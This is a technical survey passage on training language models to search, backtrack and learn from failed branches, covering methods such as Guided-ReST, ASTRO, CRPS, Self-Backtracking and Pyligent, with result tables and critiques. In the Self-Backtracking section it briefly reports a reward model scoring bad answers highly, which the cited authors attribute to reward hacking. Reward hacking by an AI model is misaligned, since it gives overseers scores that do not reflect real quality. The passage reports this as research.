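In Gandhi and colleagues' best-known result, the improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 previously unsolved training problems. Here "unsolved" means only that the problem's single trace in the dataset, produced by one of 12 solvers, ended in failure. Another solver might have found the solution. On a separate set of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 solvers could solve, the models solved only about 4%.

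The 4% does show that the models could go beyond every solver they had imitated, but they could have done so without a new strategy. A model that imitates the solvers imperfectly, or mixes several of them, will sometimes explore a branch that they all pruned. After either kind of training, the models visited more of the states favoured by solvers that aim for factors of the target, which looks like more frequent use of a known heuristic. The states visited by the APA model also overlapped less with the solvers' states than the original model's had, which could reflect a new strategy.

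### Guided-ReST: landmarks from a known solution

Plain self-training can't use a problem that the model never solves, because no sample passes the filter. The developer often knows a solution to such a problem, especially for synthetic puzzles, but models trained only on gold paths, which contain just the correct steps, did much worse on new Countdown problems than models trained on searches.

Moon and colleagues first tried using solutions as hints, giving a Stream of Search model the opening steps of an optimal solution and letting it continue. It succeeded 73% of the time after one correct step and 92% after two. However, the model assigned low probability to the resulting texts. Its average loss per token rose from 0.11 with one step supplied to 0.35 with all three, which corresponds to the typical token probability falling from about 89% to 70%. The researchers feared that fine-tuning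 on such unlikely text would change the model too much and damage its ability to search. The text also begins with the right move without showing how a search might have arrived at it.

Their solution was to insert the correct steps into the model's own failed searches. They later called this Guided-ReST, in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*. One of their examples asks for 26 from 84, 2, 14 and 15. An optimal solution is 14 + 15 = 29, 2 × 29 = 58 and 84 − 58 = 26. Suppose that the model tries 84 ÷ 14 = 6 and 84 ÷ 2 = 42 as first moves and fails on both branches. The procedure is then:

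1. Pick one of the first moves at random, say 84 ÷ 2 = 42, and overwrite it with 14 + 15 = 29.
2. Delete everything after the point where the search enters that branch.
3. Let the model continue from 84, 2 and 29.
4. If it fails again, insert 2 × 29 = 58 among its next moves in the same way.

The finished trace still contains the failed attempt with 84 ÷ 14 = 6, followed by a successful branch that the model appears to have found by itself. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned on the successful traces and repeated the process for three rounds. Choosing the move to overwrite at random worked best. Overwriting the last move tried kept more of the model's own text, which made the trace more probable. However, it often left too little room to finish the search.

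With a model of 250 million parameters, Guided-ReST beat STaR by about 7 points. Further training with PPO, another actor-critic reinforcement learning method, brought accuracy to 74.8%, compared with 65.1% for PPO without the guided stage. Running STaR before PPO made training more stable but did not improve accuracy. Moon and colleagues also tried giving PPO a bonus whenever a search reached a state on the optimal path, but this added less than a point to accuracy. The bonus can only help once the model reaches such a state, whereas Guided-ReST puts the state into the training text.

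### New strategies or familiar ones used more often

Self-training can raise accuracy without extending what a model can do. If a model solves a problem in one in five attempts, training on the successful attempt may make it succeed every time. Comparing pass@1 with pass@32 helps distinguish this from new ability, because even before training, 32 attempts at such a problem will nearly always include a success. Moon and colleagues made this comparison on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

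| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solver traces | 55.3% | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Plain self-training added | 62.3% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Guided-ReST added | 62.7% | 84.6% | 96.8% |

Plain self-training added 7 points to pass@1 and nothing to pass@32, so in this experiment it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Guided-ReST was hardly better with one attempt but solved almost every problem within 32, including problems with new targets. It solved more problems because the developers supplied solutions during training, so the model did not discover the strategies by itself.

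The results differ on code repair, where a model revises a failing program. Plain self-training raised the pass@32 of Qwen2.5-7B from 25.8% to 30.4% on one set of programming problems and from 27.7% to 35.9% on another. Reweighting could still explain these gains, because 32 attempts are too few to show which hard problems a model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 32, and doubling its success rate raises that chance to 28%.

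*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which mostly trains a model to solve on its first attempt problems it could already solve within k attempts. Giving the model a hint on problems where all k attempts had failed did raise pass@k.

Searchformer is harder to classify. Its training favoured A* runs whose random choices happened to turn out well, but on a new puzzle the model has to predict which choices will do so, which amounts to having a better heuristic than the one used to generate its training data. It may still have learned only to break ties well. With the heuristic used here, A* must expand every state whose total cost is below that of the best plan, however it breaks ties, so it could never produce a search that skipped any of those states. Lehnert and colleagues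 compared Searchformer's traces with the average A* run rather than the shortest possible one, so their comparison doesn't show whether Searchformer skips any.

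## Turning trees of worded solutions into training chains

A Countdown solver can list every legal move and check exactly whether it has reached the target, but most problems have no such program. In competition mathematics, a step is a sentence or two of reasoning, and nobody can list all the possible next steps. Researchers therefore let a language model propose the steps, and they build the search tree from its worded solutions.

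### What written solutions leave out

Plenty of worked solutions already exist, but Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that for hard problems they are a poor record of how people found the answer. The written solution to an easy exercise roughly follows the author's thinking. For a hard problem, the author usually tried several ideas first and then wrote down only the one that worked. Xiang and colleagues call the missing exploration Meta Chain-of-Thought, or Meta-CoT, and describe the origin of a written solution as

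q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a),

where q is the question, the z's are the unrecorded thoughts, the s's are the published steps and a is the answer.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting line would make every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants found it. It begins by choosing a line with about half the points on each side. The reason for this step becomes clear only later, so a model writing from left to right would need to have the whole argument worked out before it had a reason to begin there.

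Xiang and colleagues also point to the length of models' answers on a set of competition problems. Ordinary models wrote about as much as the human solutions at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1 models did the same on the easiest problems but wrote far more on the hard ones, where their lead in accuracy was also larger. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways.

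As a remedy, they proposed running a search over steps written in words, writing out the search as one text, fine-tuning a model on such texts and then applying reinforcement learning. In a small trial, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on texts with up to seven complete solution attempts before the final one. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.45 solutions at the easiest level and 5.84 at the hardest, but the best run was only 2% more accurate than the model they started from. The texts also contained only fresh starts, whereas returning to the middle of a solution requires a tree.

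### Growing the tree

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) carried out the full plan at Meta in *ASTRO*. They chose the Llama 3 models because these showed little search behaviour beforehand. Most open copies of reasoning models had either started from models that already showed more of it or imitated the chains of an existing reasoning model, so it was unclear whether developers could build the behaviour from scratch.

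Llama 3.3 70B wrote the trees, and the older Llama 3.1 70B later trained on them. For each problem, a program runs 32 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Move down the tree from the problem, taking the step with the highest selection score at each state, until reaching a state that has no continuations yet.
2. Have the model propose eight next steps. For each one, have it finish the solution 16 times, and record the share of these *rollouts* that end in the known correct answer.
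3. Pass the results back up the tree, so that the value of each earlier step becomes an average of the results below it and its own.

The selection score uses a formula called PUCT, which DeepMind used in its Go-playing program. For a state S and a possible step a, the score is

Q(S, a) + c · π(a | S) · √N(S) / (1 + N(S, a)).

Q is the step's current value, and π is the probability the model assigns to the step. N(S) is the number of visits to the state, and N(S, a) is the number of times the search has taken this step from that state. The constant c, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores.

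Suppose the search has visited a state 16 times, and the model gives two next steps a probability of 0.5 each. The first has a value of 0.75 after 13 visits, so its score is 0.75 + 0.5 × 4/14, or about 0.89. The second has a value of 0.5 after 2 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/3, or about 1.17. The search therefore tries the second step again. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its value stays at 0.5, the first step soon has the higher score again.

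This takes a lot of computation, since expanding one state needs 8 × 16 = 128 rollouts and 32 rounds can need 4,096 per problem. The values are still rough. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The values also measure how often Llama 3.3 succeeds from a state, which is not quite the same as whether the last step was correct. A sound step towards a difficult argument can score lower than a flawed step that the model tends to repair.

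### From tree to chain

To linearize a tree, Kim and colleagues first sort its finished solutions by whether the final answer is correct. Because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, they have Llama 3.3 judge each correct solution eight times and keep only those that pass every time. One example solution in the judging prompt derives 46 and then gives the correct answer, 26, without explanation.

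The program picks one of the remaining correct solutions and up to two wrong ones with different answers. It then merges their paths, putting the correct one last. Here is a small invented tree for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6?"

- A: There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6.
  - B: 25 + 16 = 41. *(wrong answer)*
  - C: Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24, and there are 4 of them.
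    - D: 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. *(wrong answer)*
  - E: Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them.
    - F: 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. *(correct answer)*

The three paths are A–B, A–C–D and A–E–F. They share step A, so the merged sequence is A, B, back to A, C, D, back to A, E, F. With only one wrong ending, the sequence might be A, B, back to A, E, F. With no wrong endings, it is the gold path A, E, F.

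Llama 3.3 then rewrites the sequence as continuous prose. At each return, the program inserts a fixed question, "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", followed by an expression of doubt. The model adds a sentence such as "Let's go back to where we counted the multiples", or one about starting over if the return leads to the beginning.

The program also inserts the question at some points where the solution is going well, and follows it with a statement that the solution seems correct. If the question appeared only before backtracking, a trained model would in effect decide to backtrack by asking it. Because the data contains both continuations, the model has to judge its work after asking.

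The training chains leave out the tree search's scores, most of its branches and the order in which it visited them. Every failed branch runs all the way to a wrong final answer, so the chains contain no examples of abandoning a bad approach halfway.

The text also expresses only general doubt, without explaining why a branch failed. The program identifies 41 as wrong by using the answer key. A trained model has no answer key, so it needs another basis for doubting an answer.

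One of the paper's sample outputs, generated after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, shows how unreliable this can be. The problem is to find how long a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The model made an algebra mistake, found a walking speed of 10.81 kilometres per hour instead of 2.5, checked its work and approved it. It started over only after reaching a total of 237.84 minutes. Its second attempt gave the correct answer, 204 minutes, but it never identified the mistake in the first.

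### Writing out the search exactly as it ran

Choosing the endings after the search hides any wandering along the way. Xiang and colleagues instead tried recording every search action in order. They used a single math problem that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved in 8 of 128 attempts and estimated the value of each state from 128 rollouts.

Monte Carlo tree search produced a repetitive trace that backtracked too often. It left states with a value of 1.0, from which every rollout had succeeded. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the search's bonus for rarely tried steps caused this. As with the A* traces for Countdown, training on such a trace would train a model to leave good states.

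They then tried a best-first search loosely based on A*, stopping at the first correct solution. The resulting trace read more smoothly, with backtracking concentrated around a few key steps. The comparison covers only two search runs on one problem, with little tuning and no model trained on either trace. It illustrates a danger of literal transcripts, but it can't rank the algorithms as sources of training data.

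Cost is a further obstacle. Each of their Monte Carlo trees used up to 20 million tokens, or about $100, and could take half an hour. At that price, the 20,700 trees that Kim and colleagues built would have cost about $2 million, but ASTRO used fewer rollouts and an open model, so the real figure is hard to infer.

### Training on the chains, and a control without them

About 14,000 of ASTRO's trees contained a correct solution that passed the quality check. Kim and colleagues produced 105,000 chains from them and kept 36,100 for training. About a third of these are direct solutions with no failed branch. The rest contain about 1.1 returns to an earlier step on average. Roughly 30% of the returns go back to the beginning, which is closer to a second independent attempt than to backtracking within a tree.

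They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the chains for one pass, training on every token, including the wrong steps. They then used a variant of GRPO for reinforcement learning on 8,680 problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The fine-tuning took about 40 minutes on 64 GPUs. The reinforcement learning took about 10 days on 256 GPUs, or roughly 1,400 times as many GPU-hours.

ASTRO's chains might help because they contain backtracking, or simply because their solutions are good, since a stronger model wrote them and they were filtered for quality. To distinguish between these explanations, Kim and colleagues trained a control model on the same number of direct solutions from the same trees. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of steps.

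The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and on two American competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before this training | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Direct solutions, after SFT | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| ASTRO, after SFT | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 or 16.3 |
| Direct solutions, after reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
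| ASTRO, after reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

The final ASTRO model gained 16.0, 26.9 and 20.0 points over the original Llama, and the control gained 14.0, 23.0 and 17.1. ASTRO beats the control by 2.0, 3.9 and 2.9 points. The control achieved 86–88% of ASTRO's gains even though its fine-tuning included no examples of backtracking.

The advantage appears on all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is small enough to treat with caution. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2.9 points is less than one problem. On MATH-500, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of problems alone. The paper reports one final model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

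Two features of the comparison also favour ASTRO. Kim and colleagues kept only reinforcement learning problems that the fine-tuned ASTRO model solved between 1% and just under 75% of the time. This matched the problems to that model's abilities, and more of them may have been too easy or too hard for the control. By the end of training, ASTRO was writing about 6,000 tokens per training problem and the control about 2,000, so some of ASTRO's advantage may come from using more computation.

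Majority voting, in which each model answers eight times and the most common answer counts, narrows the gap between ASTRO and the control. ASTRO scores 68.8% to the control's 67.8% on AMC, and 32.0% to 30.3% on AIME. Repeated attempts apparently give the control some of what ASTRO gains from searching within one chain.

ASTRO's results before reinforcement learning are less clear. One table gives its AIME score as 16.3%, while the other, which includes the control, gives 13.3%. The control scored 16.7%, so ASTRO was either 0.4 or 3.4 points behind, and learning to write searches had not yet helped on AIME, the hardest test. ASTRO's AMC score is also inconsistent, with 55.0% in the introduction and 51.9% in both tables.

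Kim and colleagues report no results for training Llama 3.3 70B in the same way because its chains kept growing until its accuracy collapsed. The method therefore does not automatically transfer, even to a closely related model.

### More backtracking and higher accuracy

Kim and colleagues give a second argument for the value of backtracking. They saved checkpoints (copies of the ASTRO model) at intervals during reinforcement learning and measured how often each one backtracked on the tests. The number of backtracks correlated strongly with accuracy, with coefficients of 0.82 on MATH-500 and 0.85 on both AMC and AIME, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

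But every point in that calculation is a checkpoint from the same training run. Accuracy rose during the run, and so did backtracking, from about 0.8 to 3 returns per MATH-500 problem and from 1.1 to 5 per AIME problem. Any two quantities that rise over a run will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Chain length correlates with accuracy just as well, with coefficients of 0.83 to 0.86.

Comparing answers across different problems can make backtracking look harmful. When Xiang and colleagues prompted ordinary models to check their work and backtrack, answers that involved backtracking were more likely to be wrong. Backtracking may not have caused the errors, since hard problems make both backtracking and failure more likely. A better test would compare chains for the same problem from the same checkpoint, or prevent the model from backtracking and measure how much accuracy it loses.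 The direct-solution control is the closest to such a test here, and it suggests a modest benefit.

A sample from the final model shows that some returns achieve nothing. The problem asks for the sum of the squares of a list of numbers with certain properties. The model proposed 4, 8, 9 and 9, miscalculated the median as 6 (it is 8.5), and got 242 instead of 236. It then started over, reached the same list by much the same reasoning, and got 242 again. Kim and colleagues had allowed each wrong answer only once per training chain to teach the model not to repeat itself, but this evidently did not always work.

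### Giving a reason for turning back

A chain that explains what went wrong might teach more than one that only expresses doubt. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried training on such chains in *O1 Replication Journey*, in the weeks after OpenAI announced o1. They call ordinary training on correct solutions "shortcut learning" and training on the whole exploration, including mistakes, "journey learning".

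They built trees of reasoning steps written in words and scored each step with a *process reward model*, a verifier trained to judge individual steps instead of final answers. From each tree they chose a path that included some errors before reaching the right answer. A language model then examined the earlier steps and wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong.

One of their trained model's solutions shows how such a check can expose a mistake. The task is to find a + b, given that (3t² + 5t + a)(4t² + bt − 2) equals a stated polynomial. The model correctly found b = 2 but made an arithmetic error and got a = −3.5. It checked this value against another coefficient and accepted it, even though the two sides were −16 and −17. The constant terms then didn't match either (6 and 7), so the model went back, found a = −3 and gave the correct total, −1. It could detect the mistake from the problem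 itself, without an answer key.

With only 327 training examples, journey learning beat shortcut learning on MATH-500 by 8.4 and 8.0 points on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both gains are larger than ASTRO's 3.8-point lead over its control on the same test before reinforcement learning, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the larger gains to the written reflections. Qin and colleagues also say they lack the evidence to confirm their wider hypothesis that journey learning explains o1's success.

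Many steps in their trees were useless in a chain, and the step after a reflection often didn't use the point just made in the reflection. They also tried other sources, including records of people solving problems and conversations in which one model reasons while another signals when to go back.

*ViCo* (2026) deals with the second problem by pruning. It trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. A variant of PUCT builds sequences of attempts and corrections, which the model trains on before reinforcement learning. Each reflection is a checklist of errors and planned changes. The search discards a branch if the new code does not follow the checklist or if the resulting picture is no better.

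In the second part of the journey-learning project, *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) turned to distillation, using o1's own answers to problems as training data. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on tens of thousands of these chains solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. They describe tree search as effective but slower and more expensive than distillation. However, distillation needs a model that already reasons well, and they expect that model's abilities to limit what the student can learn. Trees remain useful when no such model is available or when, as with ASTRO, the aim is to find out how search behaviour can arise.

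### Learning from failed branches without replaying them

A training chain can also use a failure without including it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning from Contrasts* with a method called contrastive reasoning path synthesis (CRPS). A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, explores each problem with Monte Carlo tree search. A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, then compares good and bad solutions from the tree and writes a new solution.

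The good example is the shortest correct solution. For the bad one, the program favours wrong solutions that the search visited often:

P(τ) ∝ N(τ),

where τ is a wrong solution and N(τ) is its number of visits. A path with 30 visits is therefore three times as likely to come up as one with 10. Frequent visits suggest that the error looked promising to the exploring model, which makes it more instructive than a random slip. Some pairs instead contrast the short correct solution with a longer correct one, to expose wasted steps.

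The stronger model describes how the two strategies differ and finds the first step where they diverge. It uses this critique to write a new solution that avoids the error and may explain why a tempting approach would fail. In the invented tree above, the new solution might include a warning that adding 25 and 16 counts some numbers twice, without giving 41 as an answer. The program keeps the solution only if its final answer is correct.

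Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on 30,000 examples of each of several kinds and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Taken from the search unchanged | 47.7% |
| Rewritten by the stronger model, with no bad example | 47.5% |
| Rewritten after comparison with a randomly chosen bad example | 48.3% |
| CRPS | 50.4% |

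The second row is the important control because it shows whether rewriting by gpt-5-mini, a much stronger model than the exploring one, explains the gain by itself. Rewriting did not help when gpt-5-mini had no failed solution to compare. Removing the comparison also lowered the score by 2.5 points with Llama 3 8B and 2.2 with Mistral-7B. The full method outperformed training on 590,000 correct solutions selected in the ordinary way, which averaged 48.3%.

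CRPS helped most on long problems. On MATH problems whose solutions take at least seven steps, accuracy was 38.2% with CRPS and 28.4% with the unchanged search solutions. On problems of one to three steps, it was 76.8% and 74.5%. A model that avoids common errors has fewer to recover from, which matters more as the number of steps grows. However, the method depends on the critique correctly identifying the faulty step, and checking the final answer can't show whether it did.

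CRPS uses failed branches to teach a model to avoid errors, while ASTRO uses them to teach it to recover from errors. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with chains that replay the failures, and they stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Their results therefore do not show whether a model trained only to avoid errors would start to backtrack under reinforcement learning, or would need to.

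## Backtracking as an explicit action

In Stream of Search and ASTRO, the model backtracks by restating an earlier state or writing that it is returning to one, and the failed attempts stay in the text. In another design, the model writes a backtrack token, and the program running the model deletes the text back to an earlier step.

This second design lies between internal and external search, because the model decides when to go back and the program restores the earlier state exactly. Versions differ in how the model indicates where to return. In Self-Backtracking, the token always undoes one step. In Pyligent, the model gives the number of the step to return to. *Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* (2025) uses the same method for questions about images. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), which aims to stop models from writing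 harmful text, the model gives the number of preceding tokens to delete.

### Cutting a failed branch or keeping it

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) directly tests whether failed branches do harm. The researchers took 240 chains of thought in which DeepSeek R1 or GPT-oss-120B had answered a mathematics problem incorrectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where a failed branch began. The researchers cut each chain off at the end of that branch and had the original model continue eight times from three versions of the text: with the branch, without it, and with a short summary in its place.

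| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so abandoned attempts evidently still influenced these models. An effect this large may not be typical, because all the chains had ended in wrong answers, and their failed branches may have been unusually misleading.

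Erasing finished work also saves space in the context. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to mark the start and end of each sub-problem. When the model finishes one, the program erases the working and keeps only the result. On a logic puzzle about five houses and their occupants, a model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of cases with erasing and 25% without. Much of that gap comes from the context limit of 2,048 tokens, since erasing reduced the maximum length of the working from about 151,000 tokens to about 3,300. But in a separate test on small logic problems with no context limit, the erasing model also learned with less computation.

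But cutting also removes the record of what failed, so the model continues from the same text that led it to the wrong step the first time. If it generates that step 80% of the time, it will need five tries on average to generate a different one. If it always takes its most probable step, it will repeat the mistake every time.

A short note about the failure can prevent this. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such notes, without any training, on agents that carry out simulated science experiments. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent succeeded on 69.4% of tasks when the program only restored an earlier state, 70.5% when it only kept lessons from failures, and 76.8% when it did both. But the summaries in the previous experiment never did better than plain removal, and with GPT-oss-120B they lost most of the benefit at the first failed branch. A note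 therefore helps only if its useful information outweighs any influence the failure still has through it. That is more likely in an environment the agent has to discover by acting than in a mathematics problem stated in full.

### Self-Backtracking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Step Back to Leap Forward* that models trained on search traces imitate search only superficially. A language model treats everything it has written as fixed, so it can describe a return to an earlier state but can't undo a step. They argue this leads to loops, wrong state changes and long, repetitive output.

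Their method, Self-Backtracking, starts with two kinds of training example for each problem. For the Countdown problem of making 62 from 2, 39, 45 and 10, they are:

- **Solution:** 45 − 39 = 6, 10 × 6 = 60, 2 + 60 = 62.
- **Backtracking example:** 45 − 39 = 6, 39 + 6 = 45, backtrack.

The second step of the backtracking example is wrong because the first step has already used up the 39. Training minimises the average of

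−log p(y | x) − log p(c | x) − log p(backtrack | x, c, e),

where x is the problem, y the solution, c the correct opening steps and e the wrong step. The three terms teach the model to write solutions, to write correct openings and to backtrack after an error. No term rewards the model for writing e itself, as ordinary training on search traces would.

According to a 2025 preprint, only a fifth of the Countdown backtracking examples contain a legal move that leads to a dead end. Half of the rest contain false arithmetic, and the other half use forbidden numbers. With the backtracking token, the model therefore mostly learns to catch these errors, which are easier to recognise than dead ends.

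When the model solves a new problem, a program runs the search:

1. Draw N continuations from the model.
2. Set aside those without a backtrack token as candidate answers.
3. Choose √N of those with the token, undo the last step in each, and draw new continuations from there.
4. Repeat step 3 up to b times, then return the candidate that the model considers most probable, measured per token.

With N = 16, for example, the program goes back in at most four continuations per round. To go back two steps, the model has to use the token again after the first return.

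Setting b = 0 shows how much backtracking matters, because the program then discards continuations that contain the token and never goes back. The table gives Countdown accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B. Two of the rows use a reward model, which is a separate network trained to score answers.

| Training and method | Familiar targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gold paths, one answer | 28.6% | 28.9% |
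| Reward model picks from 8 answers | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| Reward model picks from 32 answers | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| Self-Backtracking, one answer | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Self-Backtracking, N = 32, b = 0 | 70.7% | 72.1% |
| Self-Backtracking, N = 32, b = 1 | 73.5% | 73.8% |

On familiar targets, the full method scores 45 points higher than gold-path training, and 42 of those points remain without backtracking. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the token as a built-in verifier to discard bad answers. The token was a better verifier than the reward model, which selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Yang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, since with more candidates a bad answer is more likely to receive a high score.

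Rounds of backtracking after the first added little because the new continuations became too similar. With larger samples, the model missed the target less often, but a larger share of its errors were false sums, in which it altered the result of the last step to bring it closer to the target. A few lines of code would catch these, but the method is designed to work without an outside checker during the search.

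The larger Llama 3.2 3B did worse, scoring 68.8% on familiar targets under the best setting. According to the preprint, it calculated more accurately than the smaller model but more often failed to reach the target.

### From searching to answering directly

Self-training on the correct solutions from these searches makes the search unnecessary. After three rounds, Llama 3.2 1B solved 79.6% of Countdown problems in a single attempt, using 34 tokens on average. The original Self-Backtracking model had solved 72.8% with 16 samples and one round of backtracking, using the equivalent of 355 tokens.

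The final model writes the solution directly, so in this case search was mainly a way to produce training data. It isn't clear why training on these solutions helped the model so much more than training on the gold paths, which are also correct. The model may learn more easily from solutions it found itself. Giving the gold-path model the same rounds of self-training would help show how much the backtracking examples contributed.

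Yang, Zhu and colleagues also compare their Countdown results with Stream of Search, which scored 55.5% with an average of 3,160 tokens. The Stream of Search model was about a quarter the size of theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A 250-million-parameter model trained with Guided-ReST and then PPO reached 74.8% while keeping the failed branches in the text.

Their maze experiment is a fairer test of the objection to trace imitation, because all the models start from Llama 3.2 1B and train on the same mazes. The search-trace model follows Searchformer.

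| Training and method | 20 × 20 mazes | Tokens | 30 × 30 mazes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold paths | 62.2% | 176 | 50.8% | 318 |
| Search traces | 95.2% | 3,677 | 88.1% | 7,953 |
| Self-Backtracking, one answer | 89.3% | 151 | 83.0% | 239 |
| Self-Backtracking, N = 2, b = 0 | 94.0% | 268 | 88.0% | 350 |
| Self-Backtracking, N = 2, b = 1 | 94.2% | 317 | 88.2% | 395 |
| After three rounds of self-training | 96.5% | 156 | 95.6% | 256 |

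The results support the complaint about the length of search traces, which took 12 to 20 times as many tokens as Self-Backtracking with two samples (N = 2) and one round of backtracking. They don't support the complaint about quality, since the two methods were about equally accurate before self-training. Returning to earlier steps added only 0.2 points at N = 2. The largest gain was in single answers, where the program does no backtracking. Practice in recognising wrong steps may have helped the model avoid them, but the gain could also come from the extra practice the backtracking examples gave it in writing correct openings.

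### Pyligent

Self-Backtracking uses a program to produce its training errors, while *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) collects the model's own errors. Its framework, Pyligent, implements the Diligent Learner, a theory of learning to reason. At each turn the model takes one of three actions: *continue* adds a numbered step, *finish* gives the final answer, and *backtrack* names an earlier step and gives a reason for returning to it.

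Training begins with gold paths, which teach the model the format. The model then explores from points along a known solution, and a *validator*, a program that encodes the rules of the task, checks each action. Successful branches become examples of continuing or finishing. Failed branches become examples of backtracking, in which the model receives the whole branch and must return to the step where it left the valid path, with the validator's error message as the reason for going back.

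Exploration starts at the end of the solution and works backwards. If a solution has five actions, the model first receives four and writes the fifth. After a round of training, it receives three and writes the last two, and so on until it starts from the problem alone. The attempts are short at first, so it is quickly clear whether they worked, but as they get longer there is more room for mistakes that only show up several steps later.

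When the trained model backtracks, the program cuts the text and inserts a note with the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the abandoned branch. The model doesn't write these notes but needs practice in continuing after them, so a third kind of training example has a note followed by the correct next step. On 4 × 4 Sudoku, models with notes did clearly better than models without them.

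### Four grades of backtrack

A backtrack can have the right form and still go to the wrong place. Beresnev and colleagues therefore grade each one as invalid, valid, correct or perfect. The grades are easy to see in an invented attempt at the Countdown problem above:

- Step 0: the numbers are 2, 39, 45 and 10, and the target is 62.
- Step 1: 45 − 39 = 6, leaving 2, 6 and 10.
- Step 2: 2 + 6 = 8, leaving 8 and 10.
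- Step 3: 8 × 10 = 80, which misses the target.

Step 1 can still lead to 62, since 10 × 6 + 2 = 62. Step 2 is a dead end, because no operation on 8 and 10 gives 62.

| Return to | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | Invalid | The model is already there |
| Step 2 | Valid | The step exists and is earlier, but it is a dead end |
| Step 0 | Correct | The problem is solvable from here, but the return discards a good step |
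| Step 1 | Perfect | This is the last point from which the problem is solvable |

The model can recover from a merely valid backtrack by backtracking again. On one of the tasks below, about 11% of attempts with such a backtrack still succeeded, and in each of those successes the model later made a correct or perfect backtrack.

### Results against gold-path training

Beresnev and colleagues compared Pyligent with models fine-tuned only on gold paths. They used Qwen3-0.6B for the hidden graphs and Qwen3-4B for the other tasks.

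| Task | Gold paths only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, expert | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.37% | 50.35% |

In the hidden graph task, the model has to travel from a start to a goal but sees only the moves available from its current position, so it can't tell a good move from a bad one until it tries it. A gold path here is a series of lucky guesses, and a model trained only on gold paths learns little about how to find the goal. The Pyligent model backtracked about twice per problem, and 48% of its backtracks were perfect. The result shows that 300 training problems can be enough to teach a small model to recover from wrong moves. But recovery is almost indispensable in this task, so the gain is weak evidence about tasks where recovery matters less.

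Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, gives better evidence on those. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 13 points, but the results table shows 21. A breakdown by task supports the larger figure, since only Pyligent solved 25.2% of the tasks and only the gold-path model solved 4.1%, a difference of 21.1 points.

Just over 11% of the tasks that only Pyligent solved involved backtracking. These were about 3% of all test tasks, so most of the improvement must come from choosing better moves. Blocksworld may give a model less need to backtrack, because the model can undo any move with the opposite move. Backtracking was more common in successful solutions to harder tasks. It appeared in about half of those where the shortest known plan had 28 actions, though there were few successes at that length.

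Some of the gain also comes from the repeated rounds of training. Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model once on all the data that Pyligent had collected, and it solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles. With data from an exploration method that starts broad and then goes deeper, it solved 74%. Both figures are above the 65% for gold paths but well below the 82% for the model trained over repeated rounds.

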